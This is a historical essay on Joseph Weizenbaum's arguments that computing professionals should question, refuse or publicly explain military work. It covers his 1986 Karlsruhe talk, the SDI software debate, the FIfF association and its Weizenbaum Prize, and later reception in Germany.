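In May 2018 FIfF endowed the Weizenbaum Prize in his memory. One part, for students and young researchers, continues a student prize FIfF first gave in 2010. The other part is a medal for outstanding work on computing and society. FIfF hoped the student prize would support research that universities kept cutting to save money. The earlier winning topics it listed included anonymity on the internet, video surveillance and crime prediction, with none of them about weapons.

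Coy received the first medal in Berlin on 29 September 2018. He had helped to build computer science at Bremen, where computing and society became a compulsory subject, and had then held a chair in computing, education and society at Berlin's Humboldt University. In his speech, published by FIfF as *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang Coy* (2018), Kreowski praised Coy for treating computing and society as a whole when most of his colleagues kept to one aspect, such as data protection or the workplace. Floyd received the second medal, for 2021. Both winners had known Weizenbaum well and had sat on FIfF's advisory board.

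FIfF is a small association. It had about 800 members in 2004, when Streibl noted a slow decline. FIfF's undated page on a donations website, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, gives about 700. At the 2017 general meeting, 22 people voted in the election for chairman.

FIfF has, however, returned to the connection between computing and armaments, which Kreowski said it had lost sight of. By 2018 a campaign called Cyberpeace accounted for a considerable part of its activities. FIfF (2021) printed 2,000 copies of a brochure on automated warfare, killings by drone and cyberattacks. For its fortieth anniversary FIfF published a memorandum, *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, which warns that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could each grow into a world war. The memorandum describes the "unholy" connection between computing and armaments as a central theme of FIfF's work,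 past and present. It was a central theme in the 1980s and is one again today, but Kreowski's letter shows that there was a long gap in between.

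## What did Weizenbaum say computing professionals owed the public, and did they listen?

Weizenbaum thought that people who build computer systems had to ask what their work was for, and refuse it if they could not accept its purpose. He thought they also had to tell the public what their systems could not do. Many of his German colleagues took up the discussion he wanted, but there is very little evidence that anyone gave up military work because of him.

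His fullest statement on refusal is a talk he gave in German in Karlsruhe in July 1986, at a conference on work and information technology. The host was the Gesellschaft für Informatik, whose board had refused three years earlier to distribute a leaflet against computerised war. The journal *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* printed the talk that September as *Ohne uns geht's nicht weiter* ("It can't go on without us"), and FIfF reprinted it in 2021. (Stefan Ullrich and Andrea Knaut, who introduced the reprint, put the gap at 25 years, but it was 35.)

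### The kitten and the fighter pilot

Weizenbaum began by telling his audience that nobody could have developed the weapons that threatened everyone on earth without the serious, even enthusiastic, help of computer specialists. He argued that they therefore shared the blame for the arms race and had the power to stop it. They also had little right, in his view, to scold politicians for failing to make peace. Someone who carried a beautiful poster through a demonstration and then went back to a job that made the weapons possible might be using the poster to avoid thinking about the job.

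He thought they failed to notice this partly because the work was so enjoyable. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview for MIT's student newspaper, he said his own work designing the Bank of America's system had been "a whale of a lot of fun". It had never occurred to him that the work might have social effects he would regret. That changed in his first ten years or so at MIT, during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War. He kept thinking of how German academics had behaved under Hitler, and he could not sit by while his own university behaved the same way.

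The other reason was language. In Karlsruhe, Weizenbaum described a student's plan for a doctoral thesis. A child looks at a screen showing a kitten and a bear, and tells the kitten to give its friend the ball. The kitten does so, and the bear says thank you. The system would have to understand speech, turn each command into changes to its own program, and make those changes without interruption. Weizenbaum then recast the scene in military terms. A fighter pilot's computer reports a column of enemy tanks and asks for orders. The pilot tells it not to bother him with such things, but to destroy the tanks and make a note of it, and the rockets fly.

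The pilot's assistant was a real project, one of three weapons systems that the Strategic Computing Initiative listed as tasks for artificial intelligence. The American military planned to spend about $600 million on the research. Weizenbaum called the distance between the student's kitten and a young man burning to death "astronomically" large. He thought researchers maintained this distance by speaking so easily of computers that see, understand and decide.

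Weizenbaum's remedy was for computing professionals to keep asking what they were actually doing, how their work would finally be used, and whether they were content or ashamed to have contributed to that use. The hardest question was whether they could do with their own hands what their work would be used to do. He imagined asking a former colleague, whose parallel computer could help design new hydrogen bombs, to picture the dying in Hiroshima and then answer that question. Weizenbaum would discuss the argument that only something so terrible could keep the peace, but he thought the colleague had to stop if he could not do it with his own hands.

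This leaves more room for disagreement than Weizenbaum's tone suggests. He even said that the military was not evil in itself, and that as things stood a state needed one as a town needs a fire brigade. But nobody wants a fire station on every corner, or a brigade that also sets fires in the next village.

### Is the computer only a tool?

Weizenbaum's critics often answered that the computer was a neutral tool and that its makers could not know how others would use it. He said he encountered this argument every day in the building next to his office, the Draper Laboratory, which worked almost entirely on guiding missiles and navigating submarines. Some of its scientists pointed out that their work had taken people to the moon and back just as well as it would take a missile to Moscow.

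Weizenbaum conceded to ben-Aaron that a helicopter can be a gunship or can rescue people from a mountain pass, and that in an abstract society nobody could say in advance which it would be. But he thought that in actual society the military took up every result it could use, so anyone who believed their own work was immune had to prove it. In a 2001 lecture in Ulm, *Das Verschwinden des Computers* ("The Disappearance of the Computer"), he said he had once written a paper on the computer's influence on society and then realised that the title was the wrong way round. His example was a German rocket from the Second World War with a television camera in its nose. The electronics left no room for the explosive, so the military needed them to be smaller and lighter. The example does not show how much of the later shrinking of electronics was due to the military and how much to buyers of pocket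 calculators.

In "Wir gegen die Gier" ("Us against greed"), a newspaper article from early 2008, Weizenbaum applied the same reasoning to money. He wrote that a society that mainly wants wealth and power will have science and technology to match. Kreowski quoted the passage in his letter to FIfF.

Followed consistently, this reply would require people to leave science, because if the military takes up everything it can use, asking where your work will end up always produces the same answer. Weizenbaum did not go that far. He left it to each person to decide whether they could serve those ends. The Hamburg students asked his question and decided that pattern recognition had enough peaceful uses to continue. He would probably have disagreed, since he said in Karlsruhe that every advance in teaching computers to see made cruise and Pershing missiles more accurate.

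He was more convincing about the by-products of military research. A colleague at MIT had suggested in print that the Strategic Computing Initiative might lead to television sets that change channels by voice command. Weizenbaum asked ben-Aaron to imagine inviting doctors to work on germ warfare because it might produce useful antitoxins. He thought most would refuse and say that anyone who wanted antitoxins should work on antitoxins. His point about antitoxins holds, though he may have overestimated how many doctors would refuse, since the United States had found enough scientists to run a biological weapons programme until 1969.

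### What to tell the public

The duty to inform was less demanding. Opening FIfF's 1988 conference in Hamburg, Weizenbaum said that computer scientists had a professional responsibility to make the limits of their systems clear to the public. He said they should also report what the systems could do, and at the very least stop spreading "the usual nonsense". Streibl quoted these remarks in FIfF's memorial issue.

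Weizenbaum had asked for modesty in his 1971 lecture, and now he made it a professional duty. Programmers could meet it without resigning, though their sales departments might object. It also made the harder duty easier to carry out, because someone who stops saying that a computer "understands" is less likely to forget what the system is for.

### What if the Star Wars software had worked?

Opponents of SDI had different objections. Parnas did not oppose weapons work as such and had consulted extensively on American defence projects. When he resigned from the advisory panel on 28 June 1985, he submitted eight short essays on why the software would not be trustworthy. The essays appeared together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

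He and Weizenbaum both spoke at a debate at MIT that year on whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. Parnas said it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed", and that SDI would weaken the United States. CPSR's Boston chapter recorded the debate, according to Bowyer's *Video Review*. Bowyer (2002), who built a teaching unit on engineering ethics around the recording, calls the event the MIT–CPSR debate. The debate is the firmest evidence that Weizenbaum took part in CPSR's work in the United States. Jacky, who was in the audience, reported on it for CPSR's newsletter.

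At the debate Charles Seitz answered the technical objection by arguing that trustworthy SDI software was possible. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. In a further draft that summer, he pointed to a huge AT&T program that had worked when the company switched it on, although nobody had tested it in "battle". He argued that programmers could prove parts of a program correct, have a computer check the proofs, and simulate attacks more stressful than a real one.

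If McCarthy was right, an engineer who shared only Parnas's objection could go back to work on SDI with a clear conscience. Weizenbaum's moral objection would still stand, but the test he proposed in Karlsruhe would not be enough to support it, because someone who asks "could I do this with my own hands?" about shooting down a nuclear missile may well answer yes. The missile has no crew, and destroying it might save a city.

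To object to a missile shield that worked, Weizenbaum would have had to argue that it made war more likely, or that the military would put the same technology to worse uses. His remarks to ben-Aaron lean towards the second argument. He said SDI promised to embed the computer firmly in the world's military systems, and he wanted people to talk about killing instead of "defense". But the second argument rests on a prediction about what governments will do, which an engineer could dispute while accepting his ethics.

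Weizenbaum did not rely on moral arguments alone. Brunnstein and Oberquelle wrote, in the volume Oberquelle edited, that a group of American computer scientists including Parnas and Weizenbaum had attacked SDI, and that the impossibility of controlling such complex systems was an important part of their case. The two men differed more in what they asked of an engineer. Parnas set an example by saying publicly that a project could not deliver what its backers promised, and by leaving it. This is close to what Weizenbaum asked for in Hamburg in 1988, but he also wanted engineers to consider refusing work that would succeed.

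### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Weizenbaum expected his listeners in Karlsruhe to say that refusing would achieve nothing because someone else would do the work. He replied that this argument could justify any crime, such as robbing a drunk because the next man along would do it anyway. He also thought they defined achievement too narrowly. A scientists' strike would count, but he had more modest aims: to wake up students and colleagues, encourage people who already agreed with him, and put the subject on the agenda. He said that courage, like fear, was contagious.

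The robbery example refutes the excuse, but the title of the talk is still true only of computer scientists as a group, not of almost any one of them. The military could have found another student to replace the one with the kitten. Weizenbaum admitted that he was asking a whole profession to refuse, and he said little about how to get from one refusal to thousands. He offered the abolition of American slavery, which began with a few dreamers in Massachusetts, as proof that the impossible could happen, but he did not mention that abolition also took a civil war.

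People also worried about their careers. In a passage of his 1976 book that Floyd quoted in her 2003 speech, Weizenbaum wrote that courage is often hardest in small situations, when people are anxious about promotion or about those who have power over them. In Karlsruhe he added that computer scientists were neither saints nor heroes, but that carrying on was far more dangerous for them and their families than refusing. That is true if everyone refuses, but a person who refuses alone is certain to lose the job and barely reduces the risk of war.

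Meyer-Ebrecht, the professor from Aachen, tried something smaller. Partly influenced by Weizenbaum's writings, he and his colleagues ended their publications with a sentence saying they did not want their results used for military purposes. This had prompted the warning about his career, but looking back in 2008, he asked whether it had really done them any harm. His case suggests that the warning exaggerated the danger, at least for a professor. But the sentence could not stop an arms company from using the published results, and turning down a military contract would have been a harder test.

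Some people found Weizenbaum's lectures moralising or too simple. Streibl answered that Weizenbaum's analogies and plain questions made people look at their own convictions from another angle. Weizenbaum's own defence, borrowed from George Orwell, was that intellectuals had a duty to state the simplest truths in the simplest words. Barthel thought this was why people who worked with computers in ordinary companies understood him.

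The critics still had a point. In Karlsruhe, Weizenbaum called a nuclear weapon an "instant Auschwitz", an extermination camp without the railway lines. The phrase must have been hard to answer coming from a Jewish refugee, but it does not refute people who wanted the weapons to exist so that nobody would use them. He was willing to discuss that view elsewhere in the talk, but not there.

### The reception

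By his own modest standard, Weizenbaum had some success in Germany. Neumann, the Hamburg artificial intelligence researcher, said that people there often discussed the effects and limits of the field, even on some unsuitable occasions. Participants at the first German spring school on artificial intelligence discussed what the public expected of such systems and came to an odd conclusion. They thought it would be better to treat a complex program like a person, because nobody expects people to be free of errors, while many expect computers to be. Weizenbaum wanted them to tell the public just this kind of thing.

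Neumann also described a case in which the discussion had less effect. Hamburg researchers had built a simulated hotel manager to demonstrate goal-directed conversation, and in one sample dialogue it greatly overpraised a room to a customer. Brunnstein attacked this fiercely. The developers were not troubled, because they were interested in the method and did not intend to use the system in a hotel.

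Meyer-Ebrecht doubted that Weizenbaum had reached the people he was warning. He remembered a reception after a lecture in Aachen where the professors were friendly but avoided everything Weizenbaum had just talked about, settling on American foreign policy as a safe subject. Weizenbaum asked Meyer-Ebrecht whether they could go and have a proper beer, and they left. At MIT, Meyer-Ebrecht wrote, colleagues had come to honour ELIZA and the 1976 book, but then carried on with "progress as usual". When ben-Aaron asked Weizenbaum whether young computer scientists at MIT shared his concerns, he said that he did not know, but that computers would probably be developing more slowly if they did.

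He found a better audience among students and the general public. In 2007, aged 84, he appeared at a small college in Weingarten, near Lake Constance, after a screening of a documentary about him. About 350 people came, and a professor had to end the discussion shortly before midnight, after almost six hours. The filmmakers, Peter Haas and Silvia Holzinger, wrote that the college had since made the film and a discussion of his ideas a regular part of the second semester.

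Klaus Fuchs-Kittowski, the East Berlin computer scientist who had invited Weizenbaum to Humboldt University, recalled Floyd saying in her 2003 speech that Weizenbaum's work had influenced Germany and Europe more deeply than the United States. The printed speech does not contain that comparison, but it would fit her account of how he lost his standing among his old peers. The New York Times, which had no stake in the matter, also wrote in its obituary that a younger generation in Germany had welcomed his criticism.

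Weizenbaum often said that the Technical University in West Berlin had stopped plans to give him an honorary doctorate because he visited East Berlin just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Fuchs-Kittowski later tried to get him one from Humboldt University, but that failed too, mainly because a theologian objected to the criticism of modern technology in Weizenbaum's 1984 book *Kurs auf den Eisberg* ("Course for the Iceberg").

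### Military AI since 2021

Ullrich and Knaut wrote in their 2021 introduction to the reprint of the Karlsruhe talk that the devices Weizenbaum had warned about were now in use. They meant weapons that combine image recognition with autonomous flight and that people can operate from an armchair. Such weapons are supposed to kill accurately at a distance without anyone feeling like the killer. Weizenbaum's example of the fighter pilot who does not want to hear about the tanks fits these weapons better than anything he said about nuclear war. The question about your own hands is also easier to apply to a drone that hunts people than to a missile shield.

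Supporters of such weapons can reply that accuracy spares civilians. Weizenbaum had answered that argument after the Gulf War of 1991, when President George Bush spoke of a clean war. In his Ulm lecture he said that being efficient means improving one thing at the expense of others, and that people who praised the small number of American dead were leaving out the enemy's. He put the enemy's losses in the hundreds of thousands, well above most later estimates of deaths in the fighting. Even so, he was right to ask who was missing from the count, though he did not settle whether less accurate weapons would have killed fewer people.

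Other writers have used the appeal more freely. In April 2022 the blog Zona-M, in *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU*, redirected it to today's computer professionals and replaced Weizenbaum's "we" with a capitalised "YOU". The change makes it more accusatory, since he had counted himself among the guilty.

A 2022 article in *FIfF-Kommunikation*, the association's journal, suggested turning the appeal into a professional oath, an idea it credited to computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker. An oath would at least address the weak point of the Karlsruhe talk, because people who refuse together are harder to replace. It would also suit Weizenbaum's comparison with doctors. But doctors can lose the right to practise if they break their profession's rules, and nobody needs a licence to write software.
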